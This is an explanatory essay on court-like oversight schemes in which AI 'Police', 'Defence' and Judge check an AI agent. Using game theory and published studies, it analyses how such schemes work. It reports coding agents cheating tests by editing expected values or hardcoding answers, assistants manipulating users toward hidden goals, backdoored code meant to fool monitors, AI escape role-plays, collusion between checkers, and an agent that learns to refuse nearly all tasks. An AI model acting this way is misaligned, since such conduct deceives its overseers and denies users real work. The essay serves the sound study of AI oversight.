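# Courts and police for AI: adversarial designs in which AI systems check one another

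## Using AI systems to police and try other AI systems

Several proposals for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) give part of the work to other AI systems, in roles like those of a criminal court. One system looks for misconduct and makes accusations, another defends the accused, and a judge, either a person or another AI, decides the cases on which they disagree. The designers reward each side for exposing the other's errors, hoping to make honest work the accused system's best option. A person with little time, and perhaps less skill than the systems under supervision, would have to settle only a few disputes, each narrowed to a point that a person can check.

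### Work that a supervisor cannot fully check

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits software and runs commands by itself, to fix a function that counts the working days between two dates. The software comes with tests, short programs that call the function and compare its result with an expected value. The agent later reports that all tests pass. It may have fixed the function, or it may have changed an expected value in the test file to match what the faulty function returns. The developer could find out by reading every changed line, but that would use up much of the time the agent saved.

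Coding agents sometimes cheat to pass tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks that cannot be completed honestly. It changed the tests to contradict the written specification, told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of the tasks in a set based on real multi-file software projects, but on only 2.9% of those in a matching set of short algorithm puzzles. Newer models still cheat. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), developers train coding models by rewarding them for passing tests, and altering or deleting tests is a known way to game that reward. Nearly every model in that study still tried to obtain answers instead of deriving them. The general term for this behavior is reward hacking, which means raising one's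 reward by exploiting errors in how people or programs assign it, without doing the task better.

An agent can also mislead without tampering with the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how often agents pass visible tests with how often they pass hidden ones, and finds that the gap grows with the complexity of the task. In the crudest cases, agents stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing a working program, so the claim "all tests pass" was true but misleading.

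The same difficulty arises whenever an AI system is more skilled than its supervisor. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, point out that experts in chess and Go already struggle to tell a machine's blunders from its brilliant moves. They also describe an experiment in which a person was supposed to reward an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to move the claw between the ball and the camera instead, because the person mistook this for grasping and rewarded it.

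One remedy is to have a second AI read the first one's work. When Zhong and colleagues tried this on transcripts of cheating, the AI monitors caught 86–89% of the attempts on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the realistic projects, where a developer would most want help. Even a capable monitor may deserve no more trust than the system it checks, since both come from much the same kind of training. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether monitors could be smart enough to see through every trick but not smart enough to betray their owners. It also doubts that more AIs can help people who cannot get good work out of one. Court-like designs try to address this by assuming that no single AI in the arrangement is trustworthy and relying mainly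 on how the AIs are rewarded.

### Rewards, payoffs and equilibria

Most of these designs rely on a training method called reinforcement learning. An AI system attempts a task, a person or program gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal connections to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To "punish" a system here means only to give it a low or negative reward. The method strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that does so by fooling the scorer.

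A checker can be useful both during training, when these adjustments happen, and during deployment, when people use the resulting system. Its verdicts in training shape what the system tends to do, and in deployment it can stop a particular output before it does harm, even if nobody adjusts the system afterwards.

When several AI systems receive rewards that depend on one another's behaviour, they are playing a game in the mathematical sense, and a player's reward from a given outcome is its payoff. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching alone, so driving on the right is an equilibrium, and driving on the left is one for the same reason. Because a game can have more than one equilibrium, a proof that honest behaviour is an equilibrium does not rule out worse ones or show that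 training will reach the honest one.

A game is constant-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In a chess tournament, for example, each game is worth one point, which the winner takes or the players split after a draw. If the total is zero, so that one player gains exactly what the other loses, the game is zero-sum. Two players in such a game cannot increase their combined payoff, so they have no reason to cooperate, at least within the game. Designers of AI courts want the same to be true of their Police and their Defence.

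### The four-role design

On 27 April 2023, a user called Arne B posted *A Proposal for AI Alignment: Using Directly Opposing Models* on the online forum LessWrong. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The post sets out the court arrangement very plainly, with four roles. It is informal and has no experiments or mathematics. It was Arne B's first post on the forum, and Arne B admits to being "still sceptical" and asks readers for loopholes.

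The Agent is the system whose behaviour is in question. The post's example is GPT-4, a chatbot model of the time. The Police is a separate AI that receives the Agent's inputs and outputs before anyone uses the outputs. It looks for misconduct and earns a reward when it gets the Agent punished. The Police would be useless alone, because it would do best by getting the Agent punished all the time. The design therefore adds the Defence, an AI that sees the same inputs and outputs and earns a reward when the Agent does.

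The Police and the Defence each assess whether the Agent behaved badly. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, the Judge examines the Agent's input and output and decides whether it behaved badly, which also determines which of the two was right.

| Outcome | Agent | Police | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find misconduct | loses | gains | nothing stated |
| Both find no misconduct | gains | nothing stated | gains |
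| They disagree, and the Judge finds misconduct | loses | gains | loses |
| They disagree, and the Judge finds none | gains | loses | gains |

The post attaches no numbers to these outcomes, and the two gaps in the table affect whether the Defence has reason to concede. If the Defence loses reward when the Judge rules against it but loses nothing by conceding, it should concede hopeless cases. If it loses as much reward by conceding as by losing in court, it may as well contest every accusation, and the Judge will have to hear them all.

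The main purpose of the four-role design is to keep cases from reaching the Judge. A human could in principle judge every output and train the Agent directly on those verdicts, but training takes far more attempts than anyone could read. Instead, the human's values are meant to reach the Agent through the Police and the Defence, which learn to predict the Judge's decisions. The post suggests that early in training the Judge can itself be an AI that has learned from labelled examples to recognise bad responses. A human takes over as the Police and the Defence come to disagree less often.

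*A Proposal for AI Alignment* has the court continue to judge the Agent's outputs after training. An output that the court classes as bad never reaches the user or runs as code. The author considers this control essential for any Agent intelligent enough to be dangerous. The Police and the Defence train at the same time as the Agent, so that its abilities do not outgrow theirs.

The post argues that earlier schemes in which AIs control other AIs are unsafe because the AIs might work together towards a shared aim. In the post's own design, the Police gains only when the Agent loses, and the Defence gains only when the Agent gains, so the Police and the Defence should have nothing to offer each other. The post concludes that this makes cooperation "impossible", but that claim is too strong for an untested design. The rewards oppose only the Police to the other two. The Agent and the Defence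 benefit from the same verdict, and nothing in their rewards discourages them from helping each other to deceive the Judge. Opposed rewards in training also may not produce systems with opposed aims, and most of the dispute about collusion (coordination between components that are supposed to check each other) is over whether they do.

The post states some of the design's weak points as assumptions. Recognising a bad act while watching every step must be easier than carrying it out unnoticed, and the human Judge must be able to understand why an output is bad. To help the Judge, the post suggests that the Police and the Defence each write a justification whenever they disagree, but it concedes that sufficiently intelligent systems might manipulate the Judge, in which case the design fails. It also raises the possibility of adding a second Police and Defence to watch the first pair. The Police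 and the Defence must also be averse to "wireheading", or taking direct control of their own reward signals, because otherwise the Agent could bribe them with that control. Even if the court works, running several models takes more money and time than running one, and an Agent that satisfies the person acting as Judge may still serve that person's bad purposes.

### The altered test on trial

In the coding agent example, the Police receives the developer's request and the Agent's output. The output needs to include the changed files, because the Police has nothing to inspect if it receives only the sentence "all tests pass". With the files, it can find that the Agent edited one expected value in a test. The test used to expect 5 working days from one Monday to the next, and now expects 6. The Police accuses the Agent of falsifying the test.

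*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists such edits under "test-oracle tampering", which covers any change to the tests, expected outputs or other material used to decide whether a program is correct. It also warns that some of these changes are legitimate, such as skipping a test on a system that cannot support it. The Defence must therefore decide whether to contest the charge. If the specification excludes the last day, then 5 was right and the Agent hid a bug. The Defence does best to agree with the Police, which ends the case without involving anyone else. But if the specification includes both the first day and the last, then 6 is right and the old test was wrong, so the Defence contests the charge and quotes the sentence that says so.

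It could bring stronger evidence than a quotation. In *SpecGuard* (2026), an AI that cannot see the tests studies the rest of the software and writes a formal specification of what the software should do. When a test conflicts with this specification, the system supports its finding either by giving a proof that a computer can verify or by running the specification and comparing results. Either would give the Judge better evidence than one AI's word against another's, provided the specification captures what the developer wanted.

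The Judge, here the developer, can now compare one line of a test with one sentence of the specification, without reading the rest of the Agent's work. If the edit hid a bug, the Agent and the Defence lose reward and the Police gains. If it corrected a mistake, the Police loses. If the developer had forbidden all changes to the tests, the Police could also charge the Agent with making the edit, even if the old test was wrong, because the Agent should have reported the error and left the file alone. Punishment can push the Agent towards reporting errors only if it has a way to report them. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5 on one set of realistic tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the change had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

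A subtler Agent would leave the tests alone and write a function that returns the expected number for that Monday but a wrong one for most other dates. The Police would have to detect this in the code. If it does not, the Defence has no reason to mention it, and the case never reaches the Judge.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The four-role design had better-known predecessors. One was debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. In this zero-sum game, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The debaters are themselves the systems in training, so there is no separate Agent on trial. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, Irving and his colleagues hope that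 both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. They treat whether training can find such an equilibrium as a separate question.

Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to illustrate how a weak judge could supervise strong players. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch a second copy of the program reply, follow the game to its end and count the score. A mathematical analysis of idealised debates also supports the proposal. Irving and colleagues note that after training, a debater can state its answer without a debate. The four-role design, by contrast, always keeps its court in operation.

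In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes a looser set of arrangements that he calls "AI checks and balances". He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés, references or a trusted adult to ask. Some applicants want to help, some want only to please the child, and some want to steal the money. Karnofsky adds that the child might get the applicants to evaluate and criticise one another, and might then need to verify only basic facts to see who is best. For AI, he imagines auditors whose incentives differ from those of the systems they audit. One system gains by producing answers that people rate highly, while the auditor gains by finding a compelling argument that a highly rated answer is misleading.

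Cold Takes also gives two ways this could go wrong. The auditors might coordinate with the systems they audit and keep quiet about the most important problems. Or the argument between two adults might become too hard for an eight-year-old to referee. Karnofsky calls the outcome of such a contest "genuinely uncertain".

K. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, traces the idea back furthest. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed that people could get trustworthy answers from individually untrustworthy AI systems by having several propose answers and others criticise the proposals. In a 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the concept. Besides opposed rewards, Drexler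 wants many systems with different histories and different information, and few channels through which they can communicate. A court with a single Police and a single Defence, which train side by side and see the same inputs and outputs, seems to fall well short of these conditions.

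## The police: inspection, accusation and punishment

The Police decides how closely to inspect each piece of the Agent's work and whether to make an accusation. Both decisions depend on the rewards the developer sets for a conviction, a failed accusation and an inspection that finds nothing. Once we fill in the figures that *A Proposal for AI Alignment* leaves out, we can work out when the Police will accuse and how much inspection is needed to keep the Agent honest.

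### When an accusation pays

The simplest choice is one point for each win and minus one for each loss. The post does not specify two of the payoffs, so the table sets them to zero.

| Outcome | Agent | Police | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Police makes no accusation | +1 | 0 (assumed) | +1 |
| The Police accuses, the Defence concedes | −1 | +1 | 0 (assumed) |
| Trial, guilty verdict | −1 | +1 | −1 |
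| Trial, acquittal | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The payoffs of the Police and the Defence add up to zero in a trial and to one outside court. Given the payoffs assumed to be zero, the two do better jointly by avoiding trials, so they could gain from side deals.

Suppose the Defence will contest the charge, and the Police gains W points for a conviction and loses L points for a failed accusation. If the chance of conviction is p, an accusation gains pW − (1 − p)L points on average, and silence gains none. The Police therefore accuses when p is greater than L/(W + L). If W and L are both one point, p must be above 50%. If L is three times W, p must be above 75%.

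Because Judges make mistakes, the chance of conviction differs from the chance of guilt. Take a Judge who convicts 90% of guilty Agents and 20% of innocent ones. If the Police assigns probability s to the Agent's guilt, the chance of conviction is 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s), or 0.2 + 0.7s. With L equal to W, the Police accuses when s is above 43%. With L three times W, it accuses only when s is above 79%. The developer can make the Police more cautious by raising L, but only within limits set by the Judge's error rates. If L is less than a quarter of W, the Police does best to accuse every Agent, because this Judge convicts innocent Agents often enough to make even false accusations worthwhile. If L is more than nine times W, the Police should never accuse, even when it is certain of guilt.

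The Defence makes a similar calculation. If conceding earns zero and a trial wins or loses one point, it should contest whenever the chance of conviction is below 50%. But with equal stakes, the Police accuses only when that chance is above 50%. If the two see the same evidence and predict the Judge equally well, no case goes to trial. This saves the Judge's time, as the design intends, but it also hides the Judge's mistakes. Suppose the human Judge reliably mistakes some harmless kind of code for sabotage. The Police will accuse, the Defence will concede, and the Judge will never see the case that might have exposed the error.

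### How much inspection keeps the Agent honest

The Police receives every output, but some inspections are more thorough than others. In the working-day example, the Police can find an edited test by comparing the old and new files. It might have to run a function on many dates to find that it is right only for the tested date. Thorough inspection takes computing time, so the Police can probably do it for only some of the Agent's work.

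Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, approach this problem through a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker. Becker treated crime as a calculation in which the offender weighs the gain against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. For an AI, let honest work be worth zero, let misconduct bring the Agent g if the Police misses it, and let it cost the Agent F if the Police catches it. The Police inspects a share q of all acts, and an inspection detects misconduct with probability d. The chance of getting caught is then qd, and misconduct earns (1 − qd)g − qdF on average. This is no better than honest work when

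qd ≥ g/(g + F).

If g is 1, F is 9 and inspections catch half of all misconduct, the Police has to inspect at least 20% of acts. If F is 99, it needs to inspect only 2%, so severe punishment seems able to replace most of the inspection.

This reasoning takes the inspection rate as fixed. If the Police also chooses its behaviour to suit its rewards, the two are playing an inspection game. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed the research on such games in a 2002 handbook chapter. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the basic version has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one choice. If the Police always inspects, the Agent behaves, but then the Police saves money by not inspecting, and the Agent gains from misconduct again. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with particular probabilities, and some misconduct always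 continues.

Suppose an inspection costs the Police c and a catch is worth B to it. If the Agent misbehaves at a rate v, each inspection earns vdB − c on average. The Police will inspect some acts and skip others only if this comes to zero, so the equilibrium violation rate is

v = c/(dB).

With c at 1, B at 20 and d at 0.5, the Agent misbehaves 10% of the time. The penalty F does not appear in the formula, so raising it from 9 to 19 leaves misconduct at 10%. The inspection rate falls from 20% to 10%. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989. A harsher penalty makes misconduct less attractive, but the Police responds by inspecting less, and the two effects cancel. To reduce misconduct, the developer has to make inspection use fewer resources, make it more accurate, or reward the Police more for a catch.

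Agarwal and colleagues derive a similar equilibrium for an AI "solver" and an AI "auditor", with a penalty for auditing honest work. In their model, detection is perfect and the solver's violation rate is (audit cost + penalty) / (reward for a catch + penalty). If the audit cost is 1 and the reward is 20, the solver misbehaves 5% of the time without the penalty. A penalty of 5 raises this to 24%, because the auditor becomes less willing to audit. A developer who penalizes failed accusations to protect honest Agents may therefore get more misconduct.

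If the Police can announce an inspection rate and stick to it, it can stop an Agent that understands the commitment from misbehaving at all. With the same numbers (g at 1, F at 9, d at 0.5), committing to inspect 21% of acts makes misconduct a losing choice. Without the commitment, the Police inspects 20% of acts and the Agent still misbehaves in one act out of ten. Commitment also makes harsh penalties useful again, because a larger F now lets the Police inspect less without any increase in misconduct.

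A Police that follows its rewards cannot keep such a promise, because once the Agent behaves, every inspection takes effort and finds nothing. The developer can keep it by having ordinary software pick acts at random and requiring the Police to inspect those acts in full. The supply of inspections also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic game in which an inspector must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other player can count them. If the inspector can commit to its equilibrium strategy, the other player obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. An Agent that could tell when the inspections had run out would no longer have that reason to obey.

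Security agencies already use this kind of commitment. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose applying to AI the "Stackelberg security games" used to schedule patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and for the US Federal Air Marshals Service and Coast Guard. In these games, a defender with limited resources commits to a random pattern of protection, and an attacker observes the pattern before choosing a target. The defender can give more protection to targets where an attack would do more harm. For example, an AI's errors may be rarer in medicine than in coding but far more damaging, so reviewers should consider the harm errors cause as well as their frequency.

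The proposal contains no experiments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers seldom see the whole inspection policy, but they argue that a policy that works when part of it leaks should also work when less of it does. They consider it harder to quantify the payoffs, which in practice means estimating how much harm each kind of failure does.

### Paying for inspections that find nothing

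A Police rewarded only for convictions earns nothing once it has deterred all misconduct. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) study this problem in a model of human institutions, where a government pays private auditors to check AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to spend one unit on good tools. In the main example, auditors with good tools catch 60% of unsafe companies, and those with poor tools catch none. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide whether to cut corners on safety.

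Suppose the government offers a bounty of 1.2 units per catch. Companies behave well when they face a good auditor, so the good auditor collects no bounties and loses the unit it invested in good tools. An auditor without good tools catches nobody either, but it has spent nothing. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. The auditors gave up on good tools, and companies went on cutting corners in just the cases where society would have preferred them to be careful.

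The alternative, called "Vigilant Incentives", is to pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back if the auditor missed something it should have caught. A good auditor that deters misconduct keeps 0.2 after paying for its tools. A poor auditor loses its payment because the companies it audits misbehave. In the simulations, this arrangement led many but not all auditors to invest. It sometimes slowed companies where the risks were low. Adding a bounty weakened the effect.

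A developer could reward the Police in the same way, giving it a steady reward for each act it clears and taking the reward back if misconduct is discovered later. The developer would then need another source of evidence about what the Police missed, such as bug reports from users or an occasional exhaustive review by people. Another drawback is that the Police would no longer gain exactly when the Agent loses, and that opposition was supposed to keep the components from cooperating.

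Agarwal and colleagues keep the rewards for catching errors but change their size during training. They argue that systems that learn step by step will not generally settle at the mixed equilibrium, so no fixed set of rewards will keep the solver working honestly with little intervention from the auditor. In their experiment, both roles used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined the task, and the auditor either wrote one test that it expected the program to fail or let the program pass. After each round of training, a selection algorithm chose one of eight reward tables for the next round, favouring tables that had produced better results so far.

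With the adaptive method, the share of all responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% over 80 rounds. With fixed rewards, it ended at 59.8% or 60.8%, depending on the reward table. Each method was trained only once, and the "misconduct" was wrong answers, which don't necessarily involve deception. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, the adaptive method gave wrong programs on 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions, but it also declined far more tasks and solved fewer.

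### What punishment does to an AI

Becker's offender thinks ahead, but training can change an AI system's behaviour whether or not the system understands why. Agarwal and colleagues say that a system has an "incentive" to do something if training makes that behaviour more likely, and they do not assume that the system consciously reasons about rewards.

The condition for deterrence still applies on this reading. Training should make misconduct rarer if it scores worse than honest work on average across many attempts, and its average score is still (1 − qd)g − qdF. But larger fines make up less well for rare penalties. If F is 99, the Police inspects 2% of acts and an inspection catches misconduct half the time, the Agent gets away with 99 offences out of 100. A person who knew about the fine might never offend, but a system that learns only from experience has to offend and get caught before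 the fine can affect it, and until then every offence earns a reward. Many training algorithms also rescale rewards, so a fine eleven times as large does not necessarily have eleven times the effect on behaviour. Frequent, moderate penalties should therefore be safer for such a system.

An average detection rate can also mislead, because the Police will be better at catching some offences than others. Suppose the Police inspects everything and catches 90% of edited tests but only 5% of functions that work only for the tested date. With g at 1 and F at 9, the Agent's average reward is −8 for editing a test and +0.5 for writing the deceptive function. Training on these penalties would lead the Agent to write deceptive functions instead of editing tests. The Police would report fewer offences, but the developer's software would be no better.

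Punishment can also work as a threat, but only on a system that anticipates it and wants to avoid it. In the comments under *A Proposal for AI Alignment*, one reader warned that the AIs might come to prefer an outcome in which nobody receives any reward or punishment, for the sake of mutual self-preservation. Arne B replied that this would go against the "cognitive grooves" that training leaves in them, and cited *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that rewards shape a system's habits during training without necessarily becoming something the system wants. The reader was unconvinced and quoted a response to the essay, according to which a system clever enough to predict how training will change it should also be able to predict future rewards and pursue them. Neither side had experimental evidence, and the reader asked Arne B to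 run a test.

Who is right matters in practice. If penalties only shape habits, they stop working when training stops, and the court can then protect users of the finished system only by blocking bad outputs. Announcing an inspection rate would also achieve nothing, because the Agent responds to penalties it has already received. If the Agent does anticipate penalties, committing to an inspection rate can deter it from offences it has never tried, but it also has a reason to work out which acts the Police will inspect and behave well only in those. Kim and colleagues largely avoid the question, because the attackers they have in mind are mostly people, such as paid annotators who corrupt a model's training data.

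An Agent can also avoid punishment by doing no work. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining tasks, it ended up declining nearly all of them. The table of payoffs at the start of this section has no row for an Agent that refuses, and a developer would have to add one in which refusing has a lower payoff than honest work.

### False alarms

When misconduct is rare, most of a monitor's accusations can be wrong even if it catches 90% of bad acts and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones. If 1 act in 1,000 is bad, then out of 100,000 acts the monitor flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 8% of its accusations are right. If each accusation led directly to punishment, the developer would mostly be punishing honest work.

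This is a strong argument for having a defence and a trial, but the Judge's accuracy limits how much a trial helps. If all 1,089 cases went before the Judge that convicts 90% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent, there would be 81 correct convictions and about 200 wrongful ones.

A well-designed Police would not bring most of these cases. After a single flag, it should put the probability of guilt at only 8%, far below the 43% at which an accusation becomes worthwhile if the penalty for a failed accusation equals the reward for a conviction. It would do better to check again. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of accusations that are correct to about 89% if the two checks made their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same output twice.

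Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence, because it makes honesty less rewarding. If the court punishes a share f of honest acts, the chance of catching misconduct must be at least (g + fF)/(g + F) to deter it. With g at 1 and F at 9, punishing 5% of honest acts raises the required chance from 10% to 14.5%. If each inspection has a 50% chance of detecting misconduct, the Police must then inspect 29% of acts instead of 20%.

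*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from false alarms in an experiment with 120 people. Each participant talked with an AI assistant before each of four decisions, about hiring, investing, business strategy and a coding agent's access to files. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. For some participants, a second AI, called the warden, read the conversation and could send them private warnings. It could not block anything or see the assistant's internal reasoning. In this report's terms, the warden was the Police, without the power to punish, and the participant was the Judge.

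Participants made the decision that manipulative assistants were pushing for 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden helped most with investments, where it cut the manipulators' success by 45 percentage points, and least with hiring, where the drop of 19 points was not statistically significant. It also made participants warier of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it too often mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the participant.

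Whether this is a good trade depends on how common manipulation is. In the experiment, half of the conversations were manipulative by design. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, the warden's 35-point benefit outweighs its 8.6-point drawback only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations with AI models in place of the participants. In these, the warden cut manipulation from 34.7% to 12.3% but reduced honest assistants' success by 14.8 points, which puts the break-even point near 40%. Both thresholds would be lower if manipulation did more harm than excessive caution. That was probably true in the file-access task, where wary participants mostly offered the honest agent narrower access rather than refusing outright.

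### Catching a more capable system

All these calculations take the detection rate as given. In practice it may fall as the Agent becomes more capable than the Police. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly. They had language models of varying ability play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, faces an opponent, Houdini, that tries to defeat it. They compared each model's skill in each role with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven.

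| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one killer among six players, by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These figures are extrapolations from fitted lines, and they already assume a helpful arrangement called nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still, until the chain reaches the target. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of two checks that each succeed 70% of the time succeeds 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of checks that gave the overseers the best odds, but the odds were still poor in three of the games and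 hardly better than guessing in Debate.

Backdoor Code comes closest to what the Police does. Houdini had to insert a backdoor that made a program give a wrong answer on an input Houdini chose, while the program still passed its tests and looked innocent to the Guard. Stronger models won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those of weaker models. The 10% is therefore weaker evidence of failing detection than it seems. However, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and the models were only following an instruction to deceive. A model trained against a particular Guard might learn to hide its work better.

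Wachowiak and colleagues found that the warden's ability made little difference. In their simulations, the manipulator was the strongest model of its family and its target was the weakest. A warden no stronger than the target cut manipulation from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as strong as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. The study did not measure the gaps in ability between models on the Elo scale, so its result does not directly contradict that of Engels and colleagues. The warden also had an easier job, because all the manipulation took place in a conversation it could read and it needed only to make the target suspicious. Instructing the target to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some wardens.

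A weak Police can also do better if it has less to judge. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) splits the checking of an agent's work into small questions of fact and leaves the reasoning to conventional software. A language model turns the user's request into precise rules and extracts the relevant facts from the record of the agent's actions. The rules and facts go into Dafny, a programming language for proving programs correct, and the Z3 solver determines whether the facts satisfy the rules.

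In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking to start on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. A language model that reads the whole record might approve the trip because the $750 total is within the budget. The solver compares the two dates and rejects the trip because they don't match.

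Zhou and colleagues tested the method on agents built from seven models, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the method's language model. For comparison, they also had Opus 4.5 judge each record directly. The ranges below run from each method's worst result on any agent to its best.

| Test set | What the checker looks for | Direct judgment | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe actions | 53–72% | 72–84% |
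| VitaBench | Broken user requirements | 59–74% | 64–82% |
| Deceivers | Invented results and other deception | 61–71% | 90–97% |

The gain was largest for deception. In a further test, Zhou and colleagues used open Qwen models of different sizes as both agents and checkers. The accuracy of direct judgment fell from 78–85% on agents with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 62–71% on agents with 72 billion. FormalJudge stayed above 90%, even when the smallest model checked the largest. This may be partly because the solver never receives the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one cannot affect its result. Elaborate deceptions were easier to catch than simple omissions, because a forged file or a false chain of reasoning leaves more traces than an error the agent failed to mention.

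"Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority vote of three leading AI models that read the full records. One of them was Claude Opus 4.5, which also did the checking in the main comparison. If the three models make the same mistake, the test cannot reveal it. The test with Qwen models used equal numbers of deceptive and honest records, which hides how many accusations would be false if deception were rare. If a checker is right 95% of the time on both kinds, and 1 record in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 2% of its accusations will be correct.

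The remaining errors come mostly from the language model, which can misread the request or extract the wrong facts. Z3 can prove that a set of facts satisfies a set of rules, but it cannot supply a missing rule. It would find the fault in the working-day function only if the language model had included a check of what the function returns for other dates.

When the rules are right, the output can identify exactly what the Agent did wrong, which a penalty alone cannot. Zhou and colleagues showed agents which conditions they had violated and let them try again, without further training. After three attempts, Claude Opus 4.5's score on Agent-SafetyBench rose from 70.7% to 99.8%, while vague feedback from an ordinary AI judge slightly lowered it. The smallest Qwen model improved only from 30.8% to 49.4%, so an Agent also needs enough skill to use this information.

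## Prosecution and defence: why opposed advocates may bring out the facts

Whether the coding agent cheated depends on the edited test and on other facts scattered across the project, and the developer acting as Judge may not know where to look for them. The Police and the Defence can search for these facts, but each has a stake in the verdict. Economists who study courts have asked when a decision-maker can rely on informed parties who care only about winning, and much of their answer applies to AI.

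### Facts that one side wants to show

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their analysis, the decision-maker can verify whatever the parties show, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot forge one.

Suppose the Agent is charged with changing an expected value from 5 to 6 to hide a bug, and the project contains four relevant facts.

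| Fact | Side it helps |
|---|---|
| The test had expected 5 for two years, and nobody had complained | Police |
| The Agent edited the test just after its function had failed it | Police |
| The specification counts both the first day and the last | Defence |
| Another test, which the Agent left alone, expects 5 working days from a Monday to the Friday of the same week | Defence |

A Judge would probably convict on the first two facts alone but should acquit after seeing all four, because the specification outweighs an old test that conflicts with it, and the untouched test follows the same rule as the specification.

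The Defence can secure that acquittal by showing its two facts, whatever the Police does. If the four facts together had pointed to guilt, the Police could have secured a conviction in the same way. The side that the full evidence favours can therefore always get the right verdict by showing everything that helps it. The Judge only has to understand the facts presented, without knowing beforehand that the second test exists or guessing what either side is hiding. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill.

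The argument works only if each fact helps one side, and helps that same side whatever other facts come out. That side must also have found the fact and be able to show it easily, and the Judge must interpret it correctly. Most criticisms of adversarial procedure are that one of these conditions fails.

Competition is not always necessary. If only the Police reports, a Judge who knows that a specification exists can ask for it and treat a refusal as a sign that it helps the Agent, so the Police gains nothing by hiding it. Milgrom and Roberts show that such scepticism can lead a single party to reveal everything, provided the decision-maker knows which facts matter and what the party wants. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a single source that investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport, and shows that a maximally sceptical listener still learns everything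 the source discovered. But a developer who has never heard of the second test cannot ask for it, so the Defence helps by raising facts that only an expert would know to ask about.

### Two partisans or one investigator

Someone must first search for the facts, which takes computing time in a large project. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers whether one investigator could search for both sides. This becomes difficult when the investigator's pay depends on the resulting decision.

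Suppose the Judge can punish the Agent, reward it, or leave its reward unchanged when the evidence is unclear. The Agent's reward will stay unchanged if an investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, but also if the investigator does nothing. A developer who sees only the outcome cannot tell these cases apart, and so cannot reward the investigator's hard work without also rewarding idleness.

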